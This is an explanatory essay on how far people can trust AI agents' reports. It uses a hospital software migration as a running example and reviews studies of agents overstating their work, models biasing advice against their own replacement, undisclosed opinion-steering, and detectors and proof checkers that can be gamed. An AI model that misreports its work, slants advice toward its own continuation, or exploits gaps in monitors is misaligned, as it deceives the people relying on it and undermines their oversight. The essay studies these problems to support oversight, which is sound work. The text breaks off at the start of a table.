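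The direction of the errors would be better evidence of a stake. A careless agent with nothing to gain should sometimes report less work than it did, while one that benefits from looking successful should mostly overstate its work. OverclaimBench can't test this because it measures only overstatement. In Yang and colleagues' other collection, 69.3 percent of the claims that users challenged overstated the success of the work. But users have much more reason to challenge a false claim of success than an overly modest one, so the collection would contain more overstatements even if agents made both errors equally often.

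If the manager approves the move because of the sentence, she faces much the same danger whatever the cause. The cause matters more to whoever has to fix the problem. Better record-keeping would help an agent that miscounts, but it wouldn't change a habit that training rewards, and an agent that intended to deceive might learn to hide the deception better.

### Avoiding replacement

Simulated workplaces have already shown that some models misbehave when they learn that they are about to be replaced. A test from April 2026 looks for something subtler, which is whether the prospect of replacement changes a model's advice. Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, ask the same model the same question twice:

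1. They write a comparison of two AI systems, one in use and one proposed as its successor, with scores on three to five standard tests. The successor is better on average, usually by a small margin.
2. They tell the model that it is the system in use and ask whether to keep it or switch.
3. They give the model the same scores, tell it that it is the proposed successor, and ask again.
4. They count how often the model recommends keeping the old system in the first role and switching to the new one in the second.

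Suppose the system in use scores 81 and its successor scores 83. A model could reasonably think that two points are worth switching for, or that they aren't. But its answer shouldn't depend on which system it is. A model that recommends switching when it is the successor, but recommends against it when it is the system in use, has shown a bias toward itself, whichever answer is correct.

Across 1,000 such comparisons, the rate of self-serving reversals ranged from 3.5 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7 percent for a version of Grok 4. It exceeded 40 percent for 13 of the 23 models. Chance can't explain the high rates. A model that answered at random would favor itself in both roles 25 percent of the time, but it would argue against itself in both roles just as often, and the models almost never did that.

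The reasons models gave also changed with their role. As the system in use, a model would cite switching costs and operational risks that were not in the comparison. As the successor, it would dismiss the same costs and call the small improvement a critical advantage. When models judged as outsiders with neither role, they often kept the old system if the margin was small but switched if it was larger. The most biased models departed from the outsider's view mainly when they were the system in use.

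A low score for self-serving reversals doesn't prove good judgment. When Migliarini and colleagues used real models' names and published test results, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted replacement by nearly every rival at least half the time, including rivals with lower test scores. A model that always accepts replacement never shows a self-serving reversal, but it gives poor advice on whether to replace it.

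Models may also recognize that they are being tested. Telling one reasoning model it was being evaluated cut its rate from about 33 to 20 percent. Letting models reason for longer generally reduced the bias, but it's hard to know how much of this came from better reasoning and how much from guessing what the researchers wanted.

### Does a role in a prompt count as a stake?

One objection is that the models had no stake of their own. The researchers told them which system they were, and they may have argued for the role they were given, as a lawyer argues for a client.

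*Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji, 2025) offers the most direct evidence on this. The researchers asked models to match good and bad words with the names of two AI models. On its public website, GPT-4o matched most of the good words with GPT. The preference disappeared when the researchers used OpenAI's interface for programmers, where the model receives no instructions about who it is. The preference returned when they told the model it was ChatGPT, and when they told it that it was Gemini, it favored Gemini instead.

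The bias also affected the models' advice. In one experiment, the researchers posed as a hospital that was considering a medical chatbot. When GPT-4o was assigned the identity of ChatGPT, it rated the safety of a chatbot built on GPT at 4.8 on a seven-point scale and one built on Gemini at 4.6. When it was assigned the identity of Gemini, it rated the GPT chatbot at 4.6 and the Gemini chatbot at 5.1. Across this and two similar experiments, models significantly favored the option linked to their assigned identity in 20 of 24 comparisons. The differences were small, usually less than a quarter of a point.

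Lehr and colleagues argue that this was more than acting. Telling the models to be neutral and unbiased hardly changed the results. Models with no assigned identity also matched good words with "me" and bad words with "them." The instruction to be neutral is a weak test, since people who play a part can also believe they are being fair. The result for "me" is harder to explain as acting, because nobody had given those models a part to play.

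The objection matters less to the hospital manager than it might seem, because her agent also learns from its instructions what it is and which job it has. A bias that follows an assigned role will therefore affect its advice. The objection does suggest a remedy, since she could put any question about replacing the agent to a copy that has not been given the role.

A second objection is that all these models are now old. Lehr and colleagues ran many of their tests on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and the newest OpenAI model in the role-reversal test was GPT-5.2. Scores can also change sharply between neighboring versions. GPT-5.1 scored 20.3 percent, while GPT-5.2 scored 61.3 percent. These results show that the bias can occur, but they are a poor guide to how strong it is in current models.

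### The developer's interests and the model's opinions

Some of the same experiments tested whether models favor the company that built them. When GPT-4o was told that it was ChatGPT, it matched words in a way that favored OpenAI over Google 98 percent of the time. When it was told that it was Gemini, it did so only 10 percent of the time. Lehr and colleagues then invented a model called Kingo and a company that had built it. Models that believed they were Kingo preferred the invented company, although they could not have learned anything about it in training. This suggests a general tendency to favor whatever the model takes to be its own side, and is not evidence that OpenAI or Google trained their models to promote them.

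The role-reversal researchers saw something similar with real products. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted replacement by Google's own Gemini 3 Pro 89 percent of the time, but accepted Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 27 percent of the time, even though Claude had stronger test results than Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers could not tell whether the difference came from training text about product families or from deliberate tuning. Either way, a hospital that asks an AI agent which company's software to buy should know which company made the agent.

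Unlike these biases, an opinion stays the same when the model's role changes. In the word tests, Gemini strongly preferred Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to Anthropic's, Dario Amodei, even when it believed it was Claude. Lehr and colleagues think this reflects how well known the two men are. This preference is trivial, but a model could have an equally steady preference on a question that matters, such as how much risk a hospital should accept, and could steer a reader toward it without disclosing it.

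A lean of this kind is also harder to find, because the role-reversal test would miss it. A model that gives the same answer in both roles counts as consistent, even if its answer reflects a preference that the reader doesn't share. For instance, the models that judged as outsiders often kept the old system when its successor was only slightly better. That may be sensible caution about the disruption of switching. But a hospital willing to accept a difficult month for fewer medication errors might decide differently, and removing the model's role from the prompt wouldn't show the manager that the model had made this choice for her.

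## How can a summary mislead without a false sentence?

The hospital's agent can fit five of its 40 findings on its page, at about a hundred words each. Suppose each finding either favors the move or counts against it, and the five on the page are all accurate and all favorable. How much they should reassure the manager depends on how the agent chose them.

### Five findings out of forty

Say the manager thinks two situations are equally likely. In one, 39 of the 40 findings are favorable. In the other, only 30 are, and the remaining ten are problems. If the agent picked five findings at random, all five would be favorable 87.5 percent of the time in the cleaner case. In the troubled case, the chance is

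(30 × 29 × 28 × 27 × 26) / (40 × 39 × 38 × 37 × 36),

or about 22 percent. Five favorable findings are therefore about four times as likely in the cleaner case. A manager who starts at even odds and assumes a random choice should now be about 80 percent confident that she is in it.

But an agent that wants the move to go ahead will show her five favorable findings in either case, since it has at least 30 to choose from. She then can't tell from the page which case she is in, and she should have stayed at 50 percent. Every sentence on the page is true and her arithmetic is right, but she was wrong about how the agent chose the findings. If she thinks a random choice and a biased one are equally likely, her estimate should be about 61 percent.

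She would want even an honest agent to pick the findings most likely to change her decision, which are mostly the problems, rather than choose at random. An agent that chose this way would show her the one problem in the cleaner case and five problems in the other. Neither page would be all favorable, so if she had asked for the worst findings first and got five good ones, she would know something was wrong.

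Leaving things out can even help a reader. Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Should I Stay or Should I Show?*, trained a system to decide when to show people extra information, such as a computer's prediction, before they made a judgment. The system aimed to show the information only where it would reduce people's mistakes. On standard datasets, showing it selectively led to better decisions than always or never showing it. In two studies with human participants, the system's choices worked at least as well as letting people decide when to see the information. A biased agent has the same control over what the reader sees but uses it to steer the reader toward a particular decision.

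### Claims the reader can't check

Economists have studied biased advisers for more than forty years. They call it cheap talk when an adviser can say anything without penalty and the listener can't check it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that when the two sides want different things, the adviser in effect reveals only which of several ranges the truth falls in.

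In the standard example, the truth is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The adviser's ideal action always differs from the listener's by a fixed amount, b. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between its ideal action and the action the listener takes.

Suppose the hospital should delay the move by somewhere between 0 and 100 days, with every length equally likely. The agent knows the right delay but wants the hospital to move ten days sooner, and the manager knows about this preference. If she took its number at face value, it would subtract ten. She would expect this and add ten back, so it would subtract twenty, and so on, which means the agent can't credibly report an exact number.

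The agent can credibly send her a vaguer message that says only whether the right delay is more or less than 70 days. She then waits 35 days if the agent says less and 85 if it says more, the middle of each range. When the right delay is exactly 70 days, the agent wants her to wait 60, which is 25 days from either choice. If the right delay is shorter than 70 days, the agent prefers that she wait 35, and if it is longer, the agent prefers 85, so it has no reason to lie.

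The largest number of different messages that can work is the largest whole number N that satisfies

2N(N − 1)b < 1.

| How much sooner the agent wants to move | Messages that can work | Manager's typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 7 | 6 days |
| 5 days | 3 | 13 days |
| 10 days | 2 | 18 days |
| 25 days or more | 1 | 29 days |

The typical error here is the root-mean-square error. Once b reaches 1/4, the agent sends the same message whatever the truth is, so the manager learns nothing. Even a one-day difference in what the two sides want leaves her about six days off, because she would no longer believe a precise figure from the agent.

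The agent also loses when the manager can distinguish only two ranges. It would prefer that she believed exact, truthful reports, even though she would then wait ten days longer than it liked. Both would therefore gain if she could check what it said.

### Findings the reader can check

The manager can check some findings, such as the log of a rehearsal. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) analyzes a salesman who may hide facts about his product but can't misstate them, because either the buyer could test the product or the law punishes false advertising. He earns a larger commission when the buyer orders more.

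Suppose the agent rehearsed the move once and it scored from 1 to 10, with every score equally likely. The manager knows about the rehearsal, but the page doesn't mention it. If she took silence to mean an average score of 5.5, an agent with a 6 or better would show her the score. Silence would then mean a score from 1 to 5, which averages 3, so an agent with a 4 or a 5 would show it too. By the same reasoning, the agent reveals every score except 1, which she can infer from its silence. Milgrom proved the general result for a salesman and a buyer. The buyer assumes the worst about anything the salesman withholds, so the salesman does best by revealing everything.

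This works only if the buyer knows what the salesman could have shown. As Milgrom puts it, the buyer can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." He suggested studying the case where the buyer can't verify how many facts the salesman has, but did not pursue it.

Suppose the manager doesn't know whether the agent held a rehearsal and thinks it equally likely that it did or didn't. If the agent reports no score, it may simply have none to report. The agent can therefore hide any score from 1 to 4, and a manager who reasons perfectly will treat its silence as a score of about 4.6, so even the worst possible rehearsal looks only slightly below average.

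Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only some of the facts, like a manager reading a one-page summary. He showed that the salesman may present the most favorable facts that fit within that limit, while the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one shown.

Suppose the findings have scores from 0 to 100 and every score is equally likely. The 40 findings will average about 50, but the best five will average about 93. A manager who knows there were 40 findings won't be impressed by 93, and she should worry if the best five average only 70. But if she believes the agent made only five checks, she will take 93 as a sign that the preparations went extremely well.

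People are often less suspicious than these results require. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, had people play a game in which one player could disclose or withhold private information and the other then had to act. The informed players disclosed good news and withheld bad news, and on average they correctly predicted how the uninformed players would respond. Many of the uninformed players were not suspicious enough of silence unless they received repeated feedback. The hospital manager may approve only one move of this kind in her career, so she has little chance to learn from experience.

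### Choosing which tests to run

A briefer can also influence a decision while reporting every result in full. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the example of a prosecutor who wants convictions, whether or not the defendants are guilty. The prosecutor must by law report the full outcome of an investigation, but decides whom to question and which forensic tests to run. The judge knows all this, and also knows that 30 percent of defendants are guilty. She convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence.

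Without an investigation, the judge would acquit everyone. A perfect investigation would lead her to convict only the 30 percent who are guilty. The prosecutor's best choice is an investigation that, out of 100 defendants, incriminates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. The judge therefore sees a 50 percent chance that each of those 60 is guilty and convicts them all. That is twice as many people as are guilty, although nobody has lied to her or hidden anything.

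The investigation benefits only the prosecutor. The judge decides 70 of the 100 cases correctly, the same number she would have got right by acquitting everyone.

The hospital's agent chooses its own tests in much the same way. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that the new system is ready, and the manager will approve the move if she thinks the chance is at least 50 percent. A test that passes every ready system, along with three in seven of those that aren't ready, will get her approval 60 percent of the time. The timing tests that spread edits evenly over the day may work this way, even if the agent didn't design them to be easy, because a system that loses edits at a busy shift change could still pass them.

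The manager can limit the effect by demanding more certainty. If she approves only when she thinks the probability that the system is ready is at least t, the agent can win approval with probability at most 0.3/t. At a threshold of 90 percent, that is about 33 percent of the time, only slightly more than the 30 percent she would approve with perfect information. This kind of persuasion therefore works best on readers who will act when they think a claim is only somewhat more likely than not.

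According to Kamenica and Gentzkow, no other way of communicating would get the prosecutor a better result from a judge who reasons correctly. But this assumes that the judge knows how the investigation works. If the manager wrongly believes that only a ready system can pass the agent's tests, an agent that runs tests every system passes will get her approval every time.

### What these results assume about the reader

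In all three analyses, the reader reasons perfectly and knows what the briefer wants. Such a reader can always ignore a report, so on average a report can't leave her worse off than no report. Real readers don't have this guarantee, and the manager who went from 50 to 80 percent after reading five favorable findings might have made a better decision without them.

She also doesn't know the agent's bias. It may be biased toward making itself look successful, toward its developer's products or toward caution, and some of these biases would push its report in opposite directions. She can't correct for a ten-day bias without knowing whether it favors an earlier or a later move. The next version of the same agent may have a different bias.

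Another assumption is that the briefer predicts how the reader will respond and plans around it. An AI agent may instead have learned a habit, such as always understating delays by ten days. If someone has measured this, the manager can add the ten days back to get the exact figure. She couldn't do that if the agent anticipated her correction.

However, silence is harder to interpret when an agent leaves things out from habit. The customer-service agents in the study by Li and colleagues seemed to omit important restrictions by oversight. If the manager assumed the worst about everything such an agent failed to mention, as Milgrom's buyer does, she would stop many moves that were ready to go ahead.

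Milgrom's salesman and the prosecutor also never say anything false, while AI agents sometimes overclaim. All three kinds of reader understand the evidence once they see it, but the manager can't always understand it.

### How far to trust an adviser who may be misaligned

In *Robust Trust*, Dworczak and Smolin (2026) study a reader who doesn't know which way the adviser is biased. With a known probability, the adviser is aligned and reports its honest estimate. Otherwise it is misaligned and might say anything. The reader looks for the rule that guarantees the best average result, even if a misaligned adviser sends the most harmful reports it can. Dworczak and Smolin assume the worst because the reader can't rule it out, and they don't claim that a misaligned AI system would actually try to do harm.

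The best rule, they prove, is to accept estimates within a certain range at face value and to treat any more extreme estimate as if it were at the edge of that range. In their example, a doctor is deciding whether a patient needs more tests, and an AI system that has read an x-ray reports the probability that the patient is ill. The patient is as likely to be ill as healthy, an honest system's estimate is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100 percent, and both kinds of mistake cost the same. Their formula then gives these ranges:

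| Chance that the AI system is aligned | Estimates the doctor accepts at face value |
|---|---|
| 50% or less | None |
| 60% | 45% to 55% |
| 75% | 36% to 64% |
| 90% | 24% to 76% |
| 99% | 8% to 92% |

Suppose the system has a 75 percent chance of being aligned and reports that the patient is 97 percent likely to be ill. The doctor should treat this as 64 percent and combine it with her own examination. If her examination suggests a 30 percent chance of illness, the combined figure is about 43 percent, and she doesn't order the tests. If she had accepted the 97 percent without discounting it, the combined figure would have been 93 percent.

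The rule works because a misaligned adviser does the most harm with a confident falsehood, and the rule limits the effect of confident reports. A misaligned adviser also has no reason to send a moderate report when a more extreme one would do more damage, so the doctor can assume that moderate reports are honest.

The 50 percent cutoff applies to questions with two possible answers. If a fault has four equally likely causes and the adviser knows which is responsible, its answer is useful whenever the chance that it is aligned exceeds 25 percent. If that chance is 40 percent, a misaligned adviser does best to spread its lies evenly over the three wrong causes. Even then, someone who doesn't know whether the adviser is aligned and follows its answer will be right 40 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent by guessing.

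The manager's choice is a simple yes or no. If she has no relevant information of her own, Dworczak and Smolin show that she should almost always either follow the agent completely or ignore it. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that the move will go well and save the hospital $1 million, and a 20 percent chance that it will go badly and cost $10 million. The agent knows which will happen. The expected gain from the good cases is $0.8 million, and the expected loss from the bad ones is $2 million. She should follow the agent's advice only if the chance that it is aligned is above

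2 / (2 + 0.8),

or about 71 percent. Below that, she should ignore it and stop the move. If a bad move would cost $40 million, the threshold rises to about 91 percent.

The rule also changes when one mistake is worse than the other. If missing an illness is worse than ordering an unnecessary test, the range of trusted estimates shifts upward, so the doctor gives more weight to warnings and less to reassurance. In the hospital, where an undetected fault could harm patients, the manager should likewise discount "this is safe" more than "this is dangerous."

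But she can't reliably find out how likely her agent is to be aligned. Tests of how often agents write misleading reports don't give her that probability, because they don't measure intent. The rule may also be too cautious for an agent that only wants to look successful. Such an agent has little reason to invent a disaster, but under the rule she would still discount its most serious warnings.

Another difficulty is that the rule applies to probabilities, and the manager has five favorable findings instead. She has to turn them into a probability herself before she can limit how far it moves her, and she made her mistake at this step by assuming that the agent had chosen the findings at random.

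### Advice on questions without a correct answer

People also ask AI models what they should do, so some of an agent's influence doesn't depend on facts. Pradhan, Fore and colleagues tested whether models steer people toward the models' own opinions (*Advising or Convincing?*, November 2026). They used 220 contested questions with no correct answer, covering public policy, moral dilemmas, etiquette, software choices, and how much to rely on AI.

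Each of six models first chose a side on each question several times, which established its position. In new conversations, the model was either asked to argue for one side or told that the user leaned toward one side and wanted help thinking the question through. This was done for both sides of every question. Two other AI models judged which side each reply favored and how strongly.

When the researchers asked for an argument, all six models argued for either side at nearly full strength, so they could set their own positions aside. They did this less when the user wanted help thinking. When a model disagreed with the user, 46 percent of replies criticized the user's position one-sidedly, compared with 16 percent when it agreed. The share of replies that praised the opposing position one-sidedly was 36 percent when the model disagreed and 4 percent when it agreed.

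In these tests, a user was as likely to disagree with the model as to agree with it, so a user who received one-sided criticism could infer a roughly 74 percent chance that the model held the opposite view. But the model did not disclose its own view in 85 percent of the critical replies.

One question was whether a small team should keep its code in one repository or several. Claude Sonnet 5 had chosen a single repository. It offered to test the reasoning of users on both sides, but it told a user who preferred several repositories that coordinating them is especially burdensome for small teams, while it told a user who preferred one about the strengths of that choice. The judges thought both replies favored a single repository, by 2.5 and 2 points on a scale up to 4. Even if every argument in the replies was fair, the model's choice of which ones to develop would still create a slant.

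The models differed widely in how often they criticized the user's position and how often they disclosed their own view when they did:

| Model | Replies that criticized the user's position one-sidedly | Share of those that disclosed the model's view |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54% | 42% |
| Grok 4.6 | 40% | 1% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 29% | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 27% | 9% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 19% | 0% |
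| Ministral 14B | 13% | 6% |

A reply may make disagreement obvious without disclosing an opinion. For example, Grok gave a flat no to a user who favored canceling student debt. The reply counted as undisclosed opinion because Grok presented its verdict as a conclusion about the policy, not as its own view. The 85 percent figure therefore includes both hidden disagreement and open disagreement stated with too much authority.

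Neutral replies are hard to interpret too. On public policy, Claude Sonnet 5 and Muse Glimmer both gave no verdict in close to nine out of ten replies. But when they had to choose, Muse took a strong position on 73 percent of those questions and Claude on 4 percent. A reader who saw only the neutral replies couldn't tell which model had a strong opinion. The researchers could examine the inner workings of three models, and in those they could often detect the position from the model's internal activity.

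Because the questions have no correct answers, the study can't show that the models gave bad advice. An honest adviser who disagrees with someone will also find more to criticize. Pradhan and colleagues object that users don't know whose judgment they are getting, but they don't say that models should simply follow the user. In the hospital, their findings apply to how much risk to accept in return for a faster move. They provide little evidence about whether models slant answers to questions that do have a correct answer, such as how often edits will vanish.

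The evidence has other limits. Pradhan and colleagues did not compare the AI judges' ratings with human ones, and they used only one wording for each kind of request. The percentages for criticism and disclosure come from conversations where the user described the decision as someone else's. When the decision was the user's own, models disclosed a view in 15 percent of all replies, compared with 8 percent when it was someone else's.

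Pradhan and colleagues want models to disclose when their own position is shaping their advice, but they don't expect disclosure to remove the influence. They cite a 2026 study by Ibrahim and colleagues in which users were warned that an AI model tended to flatter people. The warnings changed what users thought of the model but did not reliably reduce its effect on them. If the hospital's agent disclosed that it leaned toward moving quickly, the manager would know which way to correct its advice, but she might not correct it enough.

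## Which written standards for briefings still work?

A warning that an adviser is biased may not protect the reader, but written rules can limit how far the adviser can slant a page. Intelligence analysts already work under such rules. Of the nine tradecraft standards in Directive 203, four matter most to a reader who can't redo the work:

| Standard | What the writer must do | What it assumes about the writer |
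|---|---|---|
| Describe sources | Say where the information came from and how far to trust it | The writer is not the main source |
| Separate evidence from judgment | Keep what the sources reported apart from assumptions and conclusions | The writer knows which is which and will pick out the assumptions that matter |
| State uncertainty | Say how likely an event is, and how good the basis for that estimate is | The stated probability is the one the writer believes |
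| Explain changes of view | Say whether a judgment differs from the last one, and why | The writer knows what the last judgment was and what changed it |

Compliance is hard to judge even when people write the reports. According to the editorial *Judgment and Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, Marcoci and colleagues found that single raters applied the tradecraft standards unreliably, and that reliable ratings took a group of three or more. The official scoring method also makes it easy for a tired rater to give a paper credit for labeling some assumptions without checking whether they are the important ones. An AI agent can put the required labels on every page with almost no effort, so a standard protects the hospital manager only if someone can check compliance without relying on the agent's word.

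### Treating the briefer as a source

ODNI's directive requires analysts to describe whatever affects the quality of a source, including its access, expertise, motivation and possible bias, the age of the information, and the chance that an adversary is trying to deceive. It doesn't require analysts to disclose the same things about themselves, so a reader may learn that an informant wants money without learning anything about the analyst's motives.

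This is reasonable if the writer only interprets other people's information and has no stake in the decision. But an AI agent that reports on its own work is also the main source for the report. The manager believes that the agent ran the two systems side by side because the agent wrote that it did. She should know the same things about the agent that an analyst would tell her about an informant, and someone other than the agent should supply them. For the hospital, they might read:

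- **Access:** The agent could read the test records and the planning files. It has never seen a ward.
- **Track record:** This version has prepared nine similar moves. Someone checked the results of four.
- **Motivation:** Its training may have rewarded reports of finished work.
- **Possible bias:** Its developer has a partnership with the company that sells the new software.
- **Expertise:** It is strong in programming and knows little about how this hospital's nurses work.

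The manager can use all of this without understanding the timing analysis, so it stays useful however large the capability gap becomes. Some entries are more reliable than others, though. Access is easy to establish because software can log which files the agent opened, but motivation is much harder because even the developer may not know which habits training has strengthened.

*A Spy's Guide to Running AI*, by former national security officers O'Neil, Lawler and Mears, also recommends handling AI like a human source. Two of the officers once ran informants whose reports were detailed, confident and, for months, correct. Both informants turned out to have been filling gaps with inference. The officers therefore advise asking how a model has done on the specific kind of task at hand, writing down after each report what someone has confirmed, and checking later whether it held up.

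They also advise treating an updated model as a new source, because its earlier reliability may not carry over. This makes a track record much harder to build for an agent than for an informant, who remains the same person from year to year. A hospital may get a new version of its agent before anyone has found out how the last version's work turned out.

O'Neil and colleagues would let AI collect and organize information but have people interpret it. That division doesn't help the manager, because deciding whether the timing tests show a real danger is interpretation, and she is less able to do it than the agent.

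### Tying claims to the transcript

An agent can link each sentence in its briefing to the transcript entry that supports it. The manager probably won't open the entry, but an engineer or a program can.

The entry also has to be the right one. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) hand-labeled 256 numbers from papers written by AI research agents. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's files but came from a different experiment, measure or run. A program that only looked for the number somewhere in the files would have accepted 87 to 95 percent of these misattributed numbers.

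Their checker scores how well the words around a number identify one particular result, then compares that score with those of nearby decoy numbers. Human readers agreed with it on 78 of the 85 claims it certified. But it certified only 23 percent of the claims it examined, and people judged most of the others to be traceable too. An overseer who took "not verified" to mean "false" would throw out a lot of sound work.

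FaithDetector, which Yang and colleagues built with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, checks claims in words as well as numbers. It works in four steps:

1. It takes the agent's complete report and the transcript up to that point, without anything that happened afterward.
2. It picks out the claims that the transcript could confirm or contradict.
3. It compares each claim with the record, looking for misreported observations, evidence credited to the wrong thing, overstated success and unsupported technical explanations.
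4. It marks the claim as faithful or unfaithful and gives the evidence and its reasons.

In one of the conversations studied, an agent sent off a fix and reported that the live service was "deployed and healthy." The health check result was real, but it came from the previous version, and the new one hadn't started yet. Checking a claim like this has to include confirming which version the evidence comes from.

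Yang and colleagues tested FaithDetector on 2,356 claims from 409 reports. Of the claims it flagged, 90.93 percent were unfaithful (its precision), and it flagged 86.98 percent of all the unfaithful claims (its recall). The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

That gives 88.91 percent for unfaithful claims, and the same calculation gives 97.21 percent for faithful claims. Their average, called macro-F1, is 93.06 percent. GPT-6 Astra scored 80.42 percent when the researchers simply asked it to find unfaithful claims, and it caught only 59.71 percent of them.

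These rates imply that the reports contained about 480 unfaithful claims. FaithDetector caught about 420 of them, missed about 60, and wrongly flagged about 40 faithful ones. One false alarm concerned a file that an installation command normally creates. The human annotators accepted that the file existed because the command had succeeded, but FaithDetector required a separate check. All the conversations came from public software projects, so the figures may differ for a hospital's private system.

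### What a transcript check misses

FaithDetector checks whether the transcript supports the sentences in a report, so a report with five accurate, favorable findings would pass even if the agent had left out ten problems. To catch a selective report, someone has to start from the transcript and look for what the report leaves out.

Requiring a count makes omissions easier to catch. Suppose the agent has to begin the page by stating that it recorded 40 findings, that ten of them count against the move, and that the page describes five. An agent trying to make the move happen must then either reveal the ten problems' existence or write a false number, which a detector can compare with the transcript. Milgrom's salesman had to disclose everything when the buyer could verify that he had nothing left to report, and a one-line count partly gives the reader the same check. The agent could still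 merge ten problems into one finding, or never run the test that would have revealed them.

Using such a detector in training has risks. Yang and colleagues warn that rewarding an agent only for avoiding false claims favors leaving things out. In one of their cases, an agent listed seven places where it had added a help message, and one was wrong. A good correction keeps the other six and flags the mistake, but deleting the whole list would also remove the false claim. An agent might also learn to write false claims that an imperfect detector doesn't catch.

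A transcript also can't show whether the hospital's timing tests resembled a real shift change.

### A proof that nobody has to follow

In mathematics, a reader can accept a conclusion without trusting the writer if it has a formal proof. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has passed an exhaustive check down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. A computer generally does the checking, because there are too many steps for a person.

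On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis concerns the distribution of prime numbers and had been open since 1859. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that it came without a human-readable paper because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

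The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified that the proof is correct. They had confirmed four things:

1. The formal statement of the hypothesis is right. It was already part of Mathlib, Lean's main library, and experts had vetted it.
2. The code compiles, as dozens of people found on their own machines.
3. The code proves that exact statement, according to two independent comparison tools.
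4. The proof is valid, according to several separately written checkers.

Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that he successfully checked the original proof and a version that others later cut to about 76,000 lines. Neither the checks nor the cuts required anyone to understand the argument. He is also writing a guide for human readers, but its November 22 draft was 265 pages and still relied on 13 hypotheses that it did not prove outright. Mathematicians therefore know that the Riemann hypothesis is true, but will need much longer to learn why.

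A proof checked in Lean is the best a reader can hope for when the writer is more capable, but people still have to read the statement being proved. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard on the Xena blog, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. The theorem concerns positive whole numbers, but Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would accept this version as a well-formed statement, though it would not accept any proof of it.

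Some statements take far more reading. One Lean version of the Hodge conjecture, another famous problem, depends on more than 10,000 lines of definitions outside Mathlib. The Xena post also covers 290 results that OpenAI released with Lean code. For about 38 of them, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never said it did, but a reader who knew only that a paper came with checked code could easily assume so.

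People also have to trust the checker. In July 2026, someone published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers. Lean's official checker and an outdated copy of an independent one both accepted it. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the proof was invalid and exploited two unrelated bugs. The developers fixed the official checker within days.

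Lean now also comes with proof checkers that are themselves formally verified. One of them, con-leche, has been proved never to accept a contradiction, provided ordinary set theory is consistent. A compiler bug could still cause a mistake, so a second version uses a different programming language (de Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). Breitner (2026), who created con-leche, says in *Riemann con leche* that some people feared AI agents would exploit bugs in a checker to avoid writing a real proof. He has not seen an agent try this unless asked to.

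Checking a formal proof also doesn't check any prose that comes with it. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared OpenAI's written proof about the equations of fluid flow with its Lean version and found that the two arguments do not correspond. Lean had checked only the formal one. A manager who reads a one-page summary of a formal proof is likewise reading text that no machine has checked.

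Most decisions have no such proof because nobody can write down exactly what it would have to prove. "The hospital is ready to move" depends on how tired the nurses are, how much risk is acceptable and what will happen next month. An engineer might prove that the new software never loses an edit once it reaches the database. That proof would be valuable, but patients' notes would still disappear if the nurses' tablets sometimes dropped an edit before sending it. Someone who knows the wards has to read exactly what was proved and notice the gap.

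### Separating evidence from judgment

When a report offers no proof, the reader needs to know which parts are observations and which are the writer's reasoning. ODNI defines an assumption as something the writer supposes in order to frame or support an argument. Analysts must state an assumption when the argument depends on it or when it fills an important gap in the evidence, and they should explain what follows if the assumption is wrong.

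The hospital's agent might simply write that lost edits will be too rare to matter. Under this standard, it would have to write something more like this:

- **Evidence:** In a simulated week, two clinicians edited the same record in the same second twice, and one edit vanished each time.
- **Assumption:** Edits arrive evenly through the day.
- **Judgment:** Lost edits will be too rare to matter.
- **If the assumption is wrong:** Losses could be many times higher.

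The manager knows from the morning shift change that edits are not spread evenly through the day, as the estimate assumes. If the same edits all fell within two hours, about twelve times as many pairs would land in the same second, and nurses updating one patient's record together would add more. The standard on assumptions still works better than most when the agent is more capable than the reader, because some of the assumptions are about the reader's own world, which she may know better than the agent does.

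Listing assumptions works less well if the agent is biased, because the agent chooses which ones to list. It could mention three harmless assumptions and leave out the one about the timing of edits. The manager can make such an omission harder by asking what would have to be true for the opposite decision to be right. An engineer could also compare the listed assumptions with the test settings in the transcript, which would clearly show that the edits were evenly spread.

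The same separation can keep a report from promising too much. In another conversation that Yang and colleagues studied, an agent tested a plug-in against a simulated program and told the user that it should start normally. The plug-in hung on the next try. Yang and colleagues suggest the agent should have reported the successful test, said that it used a simulation, and added that nobody had yet checked the real program. This would have taken about twenty words, and the user would have known what to test next.

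### Putting numbers on uncertainty

Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, American military planners put its chance of success at about 30 percent. The paper that reached President Kennedy said only that the plan had "a fair chance." Its author thought readers would take this to mean "not too good," but Kennedy found it encouraging.

Directive 203 now gives each expression a range, and analysts choose one of two sets of words:

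| First set | Second set | Probability |
|---|---|---|
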